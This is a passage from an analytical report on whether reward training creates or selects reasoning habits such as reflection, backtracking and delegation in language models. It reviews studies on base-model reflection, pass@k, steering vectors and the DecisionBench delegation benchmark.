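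Liu and colleagues report that every family of models they tested except Llama 3 already reflected without any post-training. The Qwen2.5 models did so most, and reflection tended to be more frequent at higher temperatures. The researchers also gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B a question that another group had used to demonstrate an "aha moment" after reinforcement learning. The base model corrected itself without any such training.

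Each model received either R1-Zero's own prompt, which told it to think first, or one that asked it to reason step by step, whichever worked better. Like R1-Zero, the models were told to reason but not to reflect. DeepSeek-V3-Base was not one of these models, but DeepSeek's own figures suggest that it also reflected, since a count that rose fivefold must have started above zero.

Many of these reflections did not help. Liu and colleagues found that some reflections in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers confirmed a correct result or fixed a mistake, while others added a wrong solution to a correct one or kept repeating without reaching an answer. They call the unhelpful kind "superficial self-reflection". In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers at every temperature tested.

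That last result is weaker evidence about the value of reflection than it seems. Hard questions are more likely to prompt both expressions of doubt and wrong answers, so the two would occur together even if the doubt were useful. Liu and colleagues also counted phrases rather than answers, so a single answer stuck in a loop could add many to the total. The result does show that the phrases alone are not evidence of successful self-correction.

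Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often a base model's answers show reflection. They gave the 500 problems of the MATH500 test to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, and to a model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They counted an answer as reflective if it contained any of 17 expressions, including "wait", "reconsider" and "check again". About 0.6 per cent of the base model's answers were reflective by this measure, compared with nearly 100 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. If the researchers sampled one answer per problem, 0.6 per cent would be three answers, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because DeepSeek lists a different base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for its fine-tuned model.

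Zhu and colleagues then tried to separate the ability to reflect from the ability to get far enough into a problem for reflection to make sense. They took the fine-tuned model's reasoning on each problem up to just before it wrote "wait", copied it into the base model's input, and let the base model continue. The base model then reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases. This figure mainly measures capability, because the inserted text gave the base model a half-finished solution in a hesitant, conversational style. The 0.6 per cent is closer to a measure of propensity. Wang and Zhou found a similar gap for step-by-step reasoning, which base models could do but rarely did by default.

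Evidence from inside the base model supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues recorded the network's activity just before a reflective word and compared it with activity at the same kinds of token, such as a full stop, when no reflection followed. The two sets of recordings formed separate clusters even in the base model, although the researchers had to use the inserted reasoning to get enough examples from it. They used the average difference between the sets as a "direction" for reflection. When they pushed the activity of the base model Qwen2.5-7B in that direction, its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 12 percentage points, to about 57 per cent, and its answers became roughly twice as long. They had not retrained the model, so whatever the push drew on came from pretraining.

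### Planted errors during pretraining

To find out when reflection first appears during pretraining, Essential AI (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Reflection is rare and irregular in ordinary answers, so the researchers created situations that called for it, using six sets of questions covering logic puzzles, computer code, school mathematics and trivia.

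In the first version of the test, another model added small errors to a correct worked solution so that it led to a wrong answer. The checkpoint received the question and the flawed solution, followed by the word "Wait," and had to continue. The second version used the tested model's own mistakes, but only on questions that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong. A further model then judged whether each continuation openly recognised and dealt with an error. Compared with human judgements on three of the question sets, that model missed some reflections but was usually right about those it reported.

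The researchers tested 40 checkpoints on six sets of questions. Of the 240 combinations, 231 included at least one case of a model reflecting on another model's errors, and 154 included at least one case of a model reflecting on its own. Accuracy rose with pretraining compute, and its correlation with the logarithm of compute averaged 0.76. After 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model corrected some of its own errors on all six sets. In one example, a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint had to find the input that would make a short program produce a given output. Its first answer was wrong, but after the word "Wait," it wrote that it thought it had made a mistake and gave the right input.

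One case per combination is a low bar, since the sets with planted errors contained between 605 and 9,070 questions. The sets of the models' own errors were much smaller, from 41 to 988 questions, which may explain part of the difference between the two totals. The researchers also counted any correct answer as "implicit" reflection, even if the model never mentioned the error and might have solved the problem from scratch. The steady rise with computation is stronger evidence than the totals. It suggests that the ability to recover from a bad start improves with pretraining, as other abilities do.

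The word "Wait," hints that the model should look for errors, and a flawed solution gives it a reason to object. These tests therefore fall between an offer and an instruction on the prompt scale. They show that reward is not necessary for a model to notice errors, but they don't show how often a model would look for errors without the hint.

### Why the answers grew longer

Researchers who copied R1-Zero's training on a small scale often took a surge in answer length as the sign of an "aha moment". Liu and colleagues offer a simpler explanation based on the reward. They trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The reward was 0 for an answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 1 for a correct answer.

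The model first learned to earn the easy 0.1 reward, most reliably by finishing within the permitted length and putting the answer in the right place. Long, rambling failures became rarer, so the average length dropped. From about step 88, the model earned the full reward more often by trying more combinations before settling on one, which made correct answers longer. Useless retries also increased, raising the average length further.

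In a second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 MATH problems. Response length again fell and then rose, but the number of reflective phrases did not fall and rise with it. The run was still at an early stage when they published the post.

According to DeepSeek, R1-Zero's answers did not go through the initial drop, so the first half of this explanation has little to explain here. The second half applies well, because an outcome reward does not penalize trying again, which sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Guo and colleagues would probably agree, since they too attribute the behaviour to the incentives they provided. Liu and colleagues conclude that training turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. The remaining dispute is about how much reflection was present at the start, and the evidence from base models favours the critics.

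### Text written by other models

The base models might have learned reflection from human writing or from other language models' answers, which had spread across the web. If they learned it from those answers, R1-Zero would have acquired part of the behaviour through accidental distillation.

Guo and colleagues address this in a supplement to the paper. They pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and electronic books, and say they did not deliberately include synthetic text. But they noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and they accept that the base model may have acquired knowledge from those models indirectly. They add that the mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to much written reasoning, which allowed it to produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could improve.

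The base model's data ends in July 2024, and OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. Any OpenAI answers in the data therefore came mostly from earlier chat models. Those models wrote out their steps, but DeepSeek observes that such non-reasoning models rarely reflect or backtrack. The OpenAI answers therefore probably taught the base model to write orderly step-by-step solutions, but are less likely to have taught it to write "wait".

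As a control, DeepSeek also gave Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model from August 2024, about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 contest, held after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies without having seen any output from reasoning models.

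The control rules out copying from o1, but not copying from worked solutions by older chat models, which had been on the web for well over a year. The reported results are scores, with no count of reflections, so they show more clearly that reward improved the model's mathematics than how the model came to reflect.

The choice of base model made a large difference in other experiments too. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no real improvement on the AIME, because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Larger base models did improve, but so did Qwen2-Math-7B, which is the same size as one of the models that failed, so size cannot be the only factor. Qwen2-Math is specialized for mathematics, which may have given it better attempts to build on. The contrast between Qwen2.5 and Llama in Liu and colleagues' experiments also suggests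 that pretraining data matters, and they suspect that it determines which reflective phrases a model uses. If the reward alone produced reflection, the choice of base model should matter much less.

### Whether a change of mind helps

A model that writes "wait" may not change its approach, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for actual changes. They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and collected more than a million solutions from successive checkpoints. The tasks were competition mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles to free a trapped car. They used GPT-4o to label whether each solution switched strategy midway, and its labels for the mathematics agreed well with human readers' judgements.

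Such shifts occurred in 6.31 per cent of solutions, even though the prompts included checks that invited the model to reconsider, and they did not become more common with training. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted a true "aha moment" only when earlier checkpoints had failed on the problem and had rarely changed approach on it, and when solutions with a shift at the current checkpoint were right more often than solutions in general. Fewer than 2 per cent of samples met these conditions.

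| Model | Task | Solutions with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |

Across all three tasks, the smallest model was right in 2.57 per cent of solutions with a shift and 16.44 per cent of those without. This gap is misleading because more than four-fifths of the model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift. The mathematics results are more informative. The same model's raw gap there was about 18 percentage points, but it shrank to about 8 when the researchers compared solutions to the same problem. In crosswords, solutions with a shift did better,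 but the advantage was not statistically reliable after the same adjustment.

Even the remaining 8 points don't prove that changing course does harm. A model may change its approach because the solution is already failing. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro lean towards this kind of explanation and describe the shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning.

Reconsidering worked better when the model was prompted to do it. The researchers had the smallest model answer each problem, then asked it again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with about 50,600 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gains were larger where the model had been less certain of its first answer. In crosswords the improvement was under half a percentage point. Some of the benefit may come simply from having a second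 attempt, but the result suggests that this model could benefit from reconsidering and mostly failed to start doing so at the right moments.

This may not fully apply to R1-Zero. Training raised these models' accuracy in mathematics by only 4 to 8 percentage points, whereas R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose by more than 60. If reward gradually turns useless reflection into useful reflection, as Liu and colleagues believe, these runs may have stopped long before that happened. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but their figures for it are hard to use. In one place they say that at most 0.25 per cent of its solutions contain a shift, and in another they say 4.96 per cent. They also report that it solved little more than half of the MATH500 problems, while DeepSeek reports 97.3 per cent, so their test must have restricted the model in some way.

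### Where R1-Zero falls on the two scales

R1-Zero's reasoning before answering and its reflection on that reasoning belong at different points on the training scale. The prompt told the model to reason first, and the format reward applied directly to how it set out that reasoning. The prompt did not mention reflection, and no reward was given specifically for it. Reflection therefore counts as favoured by an outcome reward, and DeepSeek's statement that it never explicitly taught the model to reflect is fair as a description of post-training.

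Saying that reflection "arose by itself" overstates the evidence, because base models from several families already reflected at a low rate, and the OLMo-2 checkpoints could recover from errors well before pretraining was complete. Reinforcement learning made reflection far more common in R1-Zero and probably more useful. The largest runs may also have produced strategies that the base model could not have reached, but word counts cannot show whether they did. A better test is whether the trained model solves problems that its base model fails even after a great many attempts.

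## Whether reward training creates strategies or selects existing ones

An outcome reward could make the base model's existing strategies more common, or it could create new ones. Researchers have mostly tried to tell which happens by looking for the trained model's strategies in the base model.

### How a rare habit becomes common

A simplified model shows how much selection can do by itself. Suppose that a language model checks its work in some attempts and not in others, and that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its success rate. If $q_t$ is the share with a check after round $t$, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the success rates with and without one, then

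$$\frac{q_{t+1}}{1-q_{t+1}} = \frac{s_1}{s_0} \cdot \frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$$

If attempts with a check succeed twice as often as the others, the odds that an attempt includes a check double in every round of training. In this example, checks start in 0.6 per cent of attempts, about the rate of reflection that Zhu and colleagues measured in a small base model.

| Round | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
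| Attempts with a check | 0.6% | 4.6% | 16% | 61% | 86% |

Most of the growth happens within a few rounds, even though the advantage of checking never changes. The model must already have been checking sometimes, because a strategy it never tries has odds of zero, and doubling them leaves them at zero. Someone who saw only these counts might still conclude that the model had suddenly discovered checking. A strategy that succeeds less often than the alternatives gradually disappears.

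Language models rarely give any continuation a probability of exactly zero, but training uses only the attempts it samples. With 16 attempts per question, as in R1-Zero's training, a strategy used in 0.6 per cent of attempts appears for about one question in eleven, and a strategy used once in a million attempts appears for about one in 62,500. The simplified model treats strategies as separate items, but in a real network, rewarding one habit can change others, and two familiar habits may combine into something that no earlier attempt contained. Most of the disagreement is about how often that happens.

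Likewise, if an agent never delegates work during training, an outcome reward cannot reinforce delegation, however useful a helper would have been.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

A single attempt per problem will usually miss a strategy that the base model rarely uses. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

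$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 per cent. To estimate this kind of chance with less noise, researchers usually draw $n$ samples, more than the $k$ they need, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the chance that $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$ include at least one correct one, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

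Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare models before and after training with an outcome reward. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, and other models on programming and on problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher before training than after it when allowed 128 attempts.

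An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| Model | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| Trained | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A but has eliminated the rare approach that worked on problem B. Yue and colleagues believe that something like this happens on a large scale. They followed a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters through one training run, using new problems from the same source as the training problems (Omni-MATH) and an outside test (MATH500):

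| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt (%) | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts (%) | MATH500, 1 attempt (%) | MATH500, 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers support a weaker claim than the paper's, that base models consistently outperform reward-trained models at large $k$. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on the new Omni-MATH problems. Most of the differences were around one percentage point or less. Reward training greatly improved first-attempt scores, but many-attempt scores stayed about the same until longer training began to lower them.

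The lists of solved problems are more direct evidence of selection. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a similar comparison on about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on just two problems.

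In mathematics, a model that tries hundreds of times can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of six AIME problems, and from the trained model for four of six. Their standard may have been generous, because one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. In the same solution, though, the base model twice identifies a contradiction and starts again.

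Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. Demonstrations can contain approaches that the model learning from them would almost never have tried by itself.

### Longer training and new combinations

Some researchers object that such training runs are too short. Nvidia's ProRL project argued in 2025 that prolonged training with reward expands the range of problems a model can solve. In the run shown above, more training made the many-attempt scores worse, but that run used only 2,000 problems. At 128 problems per step, the model would have gone through them about 29 times in 450 steps. Such repetition might narrow the range of problems it can solve in a way that training on a larger, more varied collection would not. The run was also much shorter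 than DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, which lasted more than 8,000 steps.

The effect of reward training also depends on the kind of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that it increased the range of Zebra puzzles that models could solve. These logic puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out who owns what, are probably much rarer in pretraining text than school mathematics. On the AIME, the pass@k curves of the 7-billion-parameter base and trained models crossed, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but at 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead throughout. The same paper cautions that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

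A model might also acquire a new strategy by combining old ones. In experiments described in the blog post *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, researchers first taught a model individual operations that each turn one string of letters into another. They then rewarded it for correct results on tasks that applied one operation to the output of another. The model learned combinations it had not practised, including chains of more than two operations, but only if the rewarded tasks required combining operations. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar approach to mathematics problems, joining two so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Compared with reward training on single problems, this raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion.

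Other experiments found much less evidence that reward training creates new strategies. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reward on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but did not reliably improve on problems that needed both. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this directly with chains of small algebra problems. If the initial fine-tuning included some two-part chains, reward training led to large improvements on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, there was no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

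*Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with the string experiments. One possible explanation is that the models differed in how often they successfully combined two steps before reward training. Reward can amplify this ability if a model succeeds once in a few hundred attempts, but not if it practically never succeeds. If this explanation is right, both results are compatible with the simplified model, but a trained model could still solve long chains that its base version would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

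Pass@k can hide such changes because it records only whether an answer was right. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents solutions to Countdown, a number game used in several of these experiments, as trees of operations. The tree for $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ divides the work evenly into two smaller tasks, while the tree for $a-(b-(c-d))$ is a long chain to one side. Reward training enabled models to use tree shapes they had not seen in training and to handle more numbers. They mastered the even shapes earlier, and chains nested to the right remained difficult. A model that reuses small solutions in new arrangements has learned something more general than a list of answers, though it may already have known all of the small solutions.

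*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks built from known operations, so the researchers knew what the base models had already seen. Models could generalise to rare contexts only if they had had at least a little exposure to them during pretraining. With the same amount of computation, models given an intermediate stage of training before reward training also did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest unfamiliar tasks than models given reward training alone. These results support the view that reward training selects existing strategies, though a small amount of earlier exposure can be enough.

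The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may partly come from rewarding each attempt separately. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards a model for succeeding at least once in a group of attempts, so it can try unusual approaches with less risk of losing reward. Ordinary training afterwards also improved the model's single-attempt scores.

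### Two small models on Countdown

If reward mostly amplifies existing habits, two models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, base models of about the same size, for 250 steps on the arithmetic game Countdown. A typical problem is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with $(30-25+3)\times4$. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama only about 30.

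Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result against the target
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that is failing
- setting subgoals, or dividing the problem into smaller ones
- backward chaining, or working back from the target to the numbers

Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. As Qwen improved during training, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, generally used the behaviours more than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

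The researchers then taught Llama the missing behaviours by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular combinations of them. When they repeated the reward training, Llama's performance matched Qwen's. Fine-tuning it instead on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as Claude's solutions, left it at roughly 30 to 35 per cent, so the improvement did not come just from writing longer answers.

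Llama improved just as much when all of Claude's solutions were wrong, provided they showed the right behaviours. This suggests that the examples mainly taught Llama to try things, notice failure and try something else, rather than how to get Countdown answers, and that the reward then favoured the attempts that worked. When the examples showed all four behaviours, reward training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. But when the examples paired backtracking with just one of those two, that behaviour survived. Whether a behaviour survived therefore depended partly on the alternatives available, an effect that the simplified model with fixed success rates captures only crudely.

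These habits could also come from pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were uncommon even there. They selected documents that contained the four behaviours, had another model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this text. This version also performed about as well as Qwen after reward training. A version trained on similarly rewritten documents without the behaviours improved little, so neither the format nor the extra mathematics can explain the result.

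The experiments show that initial habits can cause later success, at least for two small models on one game. They don't show how Qwen acquired its habits. The Llama that received Claude's examples had been shown the behaviours, so its later backtracking should be attributed to demonstration as well as outcome reward. The training of the Llama that received the enriched web text is harder to classify, because a developer could choose the same data long before post-training and never describe it as teaching a model to backtrack.

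### Knowing how and knowing when

Even if a base model has the right habits, it may use them at the wrong moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the ability to carry out a reasoning step from the choice of when to do so. They built a combination of a base model and its trained version:

1. They recorded the trained model's internal activity for each sentence of its reasoning. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in such activity, sorted the sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step.
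2. For each kind of step, they trained a vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activity.
3. The base model then wrote the answer to a new problem. Whenever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers used the trained model's activity to decide which vector to add.
4. They measured how much of the difference in accuracy between the base and trained models this combination recovered.

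They tested nine pairs of models, including four trained with reward alone, from a series called Open-Reasoner-Zero, and four that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. QwQ-32B, a model from the developers of Qwen, had received both demonstrations and reward. The results on MATH500 include these:

| Trained model | Training | Base (%) | Combination (%) | Trained (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
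| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reward | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reward | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Demonstrations | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Demonstrations | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14 |

Across three mathematics tests, the combination recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for the reward-trained models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 per cent for those trained on demonstrations, but their published results reach that average only with QwQ-32B included; the four distilled models alone average between 8 and 9 per cent. They conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform (a change in propensity, in this report's terms), while distillation also changes the steps themselves.

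For the reward-trained pairs, the researchers intervened on only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. In two of these pairs, the full method recovered an average of about 77 per cent of the gap across two of the tests. Choosing the kind of step at random each time reduced that to between 20 and 28 per cent, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did with no intervention.

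But the combination relied heavily on the trained model, which ran alongside the base model and determined when to intervene. The researchers had also trained the vectors to make the base model reproduce the trained model's next token. A few vectors can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, but they may contain something that reward training added. The result also doesn't rule out new abilities in larger models. For the reward-trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the combination recovered only about half of the gap on the third test, a further set of competition problems. The researchers acknowledge that the poor results for distilled models may just mean they failed to find the right vectors.

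### Dialogue inside one chain of thought

Trained models sometimes write their reasoning as if several people were discussing the problem, with questions, objections and changes of mind. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps models reason and that rewarding correct answers makes it more common. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with instruction-tuned models from the same families on 8,262 problems, and used another language model to label the reasoning. After controlling for the length of the text, they found that R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its instruction-tuned counterpart to ask a question and answer it, and about 21 points more likely to shift perspective. R1 did both more often on harder problems.

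DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples in a conversational style, and QwQ-32B also learned from demonstrations, so this comparison can't show that the dialogue arose from reward alone. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained the base model Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, with 90 per cent of the reward for a correct answer and 10 per cent for the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent in 250 steps. Questions with answers and conflicts between perspectives became more frequent, although neither was directly rewarded. By step 120 the model was writing "we" and remarks such as "Again no luck". Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while attempts to reconcile opposing views barely increased.

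Part of this rise may just be an increase in reflection. The researchers' examples of conflicting perspectives include "Wait, that can't be right" and "No, actually", which could equally be one reasoner correcting itself. Gandhi and colleagues had already found that the same base model checked its work and backtracked on the same game before any reward training. Kim and colleagues also asked the labelling model to identify the different speakers. It did this fairly well for real debates with hidden names, attributing 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers. But those debates involved several real people, and a chain of thought has no correct number of "speakers" to check the model's answer against.

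Two further experiments suggest that the conversational form has some effect. In one, the researchers amplified an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. The model also verified and backtracked more, and in a statistical analysis such behaviours accounted for part of the improvement. In the other, they fine-tuned small models on either dialogues or single-voice solutions to the same problems before reward training. After 40 steps of reward training, Qwen's accuracy was about 38 per cent with dialogues and 28 per cent with monologues. The difference was larger for Llama, at 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. Qwen without this fine-tuning eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so the dialogues mainly sped up its learning.

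A single network writes all the voices in these exchanges, one token after another, and each "speaker" has access to everything written so far. No separate agent takes on a subtask, so this is not delegation, even though some of the exchanges resemble teamwork. In the Countdown experiment, for example, the labelling model described one voice as trying out combinations and another as considering whether the problem could be solved at all. The early GPT-3 user who split a sum between two copies of the model came closer to delegation, although the user divided the work.

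An increase in internal dialogue is also weak evidence about how often a model would delegate to another agent. A model can continue a conversation in its own text without any tool, but to delegate, it has to start another agent, describe the task, wait and decide whether to trust the answer. The models in the Countdown experiments had no other agents available.

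## Models offered a helper and left to decide whether to use it

To measure how often a model asks for help, researchers have to give it a helper. Most agent systems do this through a tool. The scaffold sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs the model has to provide. To delegate, the model calls one of these tools and describes the subtask. The scaffold passes the description to a second model, waits for it to finish and adds its reply to the first model's context. Coding assistants such as Claude Code offer their sub-agents in much the same way.

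Giving a model a delegation tool already hints that it could delegate. The tool that Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built for *DecisionBench* has the description "Delegate the current subtask to a named peer model" and a blank field labelled "subtask". The model therefore has information before it starts work that the task may have subtasks, that other models are available and that handing work to them is acceptable. Because the option to delegate is supplied, the informative results are how often the model uses it, on which tasks, and whether it chooses well.

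### The design of DecisionBench

Gao and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. Each model took a turn as orchestrator and could call any of the other ten. The helper received only the subtask as the orchestrator had written it, with none of the earlier conversation. The orchestrator could make up to ten calls per task, or none.

The tasks came from three existing test suites. GAIA's questions take several steps of research and tool use to answer. In tau-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent for an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's rules. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right software functions over several turns of a conversation. The researchers set aside a fifth of the tasks to measure what each model was good at, and used the rest for the experiment.

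Each of the 11 models attempted all 425 remaining tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 runs. In the first condition, the orchestrator got only the names of its peers. In three others, its prompt also described their strengths and weaknesses, and it could look up a fuller profile of any peer. The descriptions came from public claims and rankings in one of these conditions, statistics from the set-aside tasks in another, and the opinions of two other language models in the third. In the last condition, the orchestrator could look up the statistical profiles but had no descriptions in its prompt.

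The names-only condition is the closest to an unprompted choice, but its prompt was not neutral. The model was told that it was "an orchestrator agent" that could "invoke peer language models", that cost mattered, and that fewer tool calls were preferable where the results would be the same. The quoted phrases probably encouraged delegation and the advice about cost probably discouraged it, so the rates below reflect this prompt as much as the models.

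### How often the models asked for help

When the models were given only the helpers' names, they made an average of 0.02 calls per task on tau-bench, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.41 on GAIA. The share of tasks with any delegation was lower, because a model could call several helpers in one task. Gao and colleagues report that, across the conditions, the models delegated in 15 to 30 per cent of GAIA tasks and around 10 per cent of BFCL tasks.

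The differences in delegation between suites look sensible. A GAIA question can often be split into parts that make sense on their own, such as finding a date in a document. A customer's request on tau-bench depends on the conversation so far and on the company's rules, and a helper would have neither unless the orchestrator copied them out. The researchers recorded only 89 calls to the helper on tau-bench in 7,260 runs over all five conditions, which they attribute to models sticking to the rules they had been given.

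The 11 models differed widely in how often they delegated, which the averages don't show. In the data on same-vendor calls, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each made 594 calls, GPT-5.5 made 52 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 27, although every model had the same tasks. DeepSeek's smaller model delegated 22 times as often as its larger one. Smaller models may ask for help more often because they get stuck more often, or the two DeepSeek models may have had different post-training. DecisionBench can't distinguish between these explanations.

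Extra information about the peers made the models delegate less:

| Information about peers | Calls per GAIA task | Calls per BFCL task | GAIA score (%) | Best-ranked peer chosen (%) | Calls scored for choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 40.7 | 14.2 | 339 |
| Public claims in the prompt | 0.28 | 0.12 | 39.5 | 7.5 | 227 |
| Statistics in the prompt | 0.31 | 0.13 | 40.3 | 20.8 | 250 |
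| Model-written opinions in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.12 | 39.3 | 15.5 | 233 |
| Profiles on demand only | 0.19 | 0.06 | 40.8 | 29.5 | 122 |

The information in the profiles may not have caused the drop in calls, though. In all four conditions with profiles, the researchers also added advice on when to delegate, which could have reduced calls by itself. It warned against delegating when the gain would be smaller than the cost, or when the user had asked the model to do the work itself. The second and last of these conditions give the cleanest comparison, because they had the same advice and the same statistical profiles. Taking the descriptions out of the prompt reduced calls on GAIA from 0.31 to 0.19 per task. Listing colleagues and their strengths therefore seems to encourage models further to use them.

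### Which helper they chose

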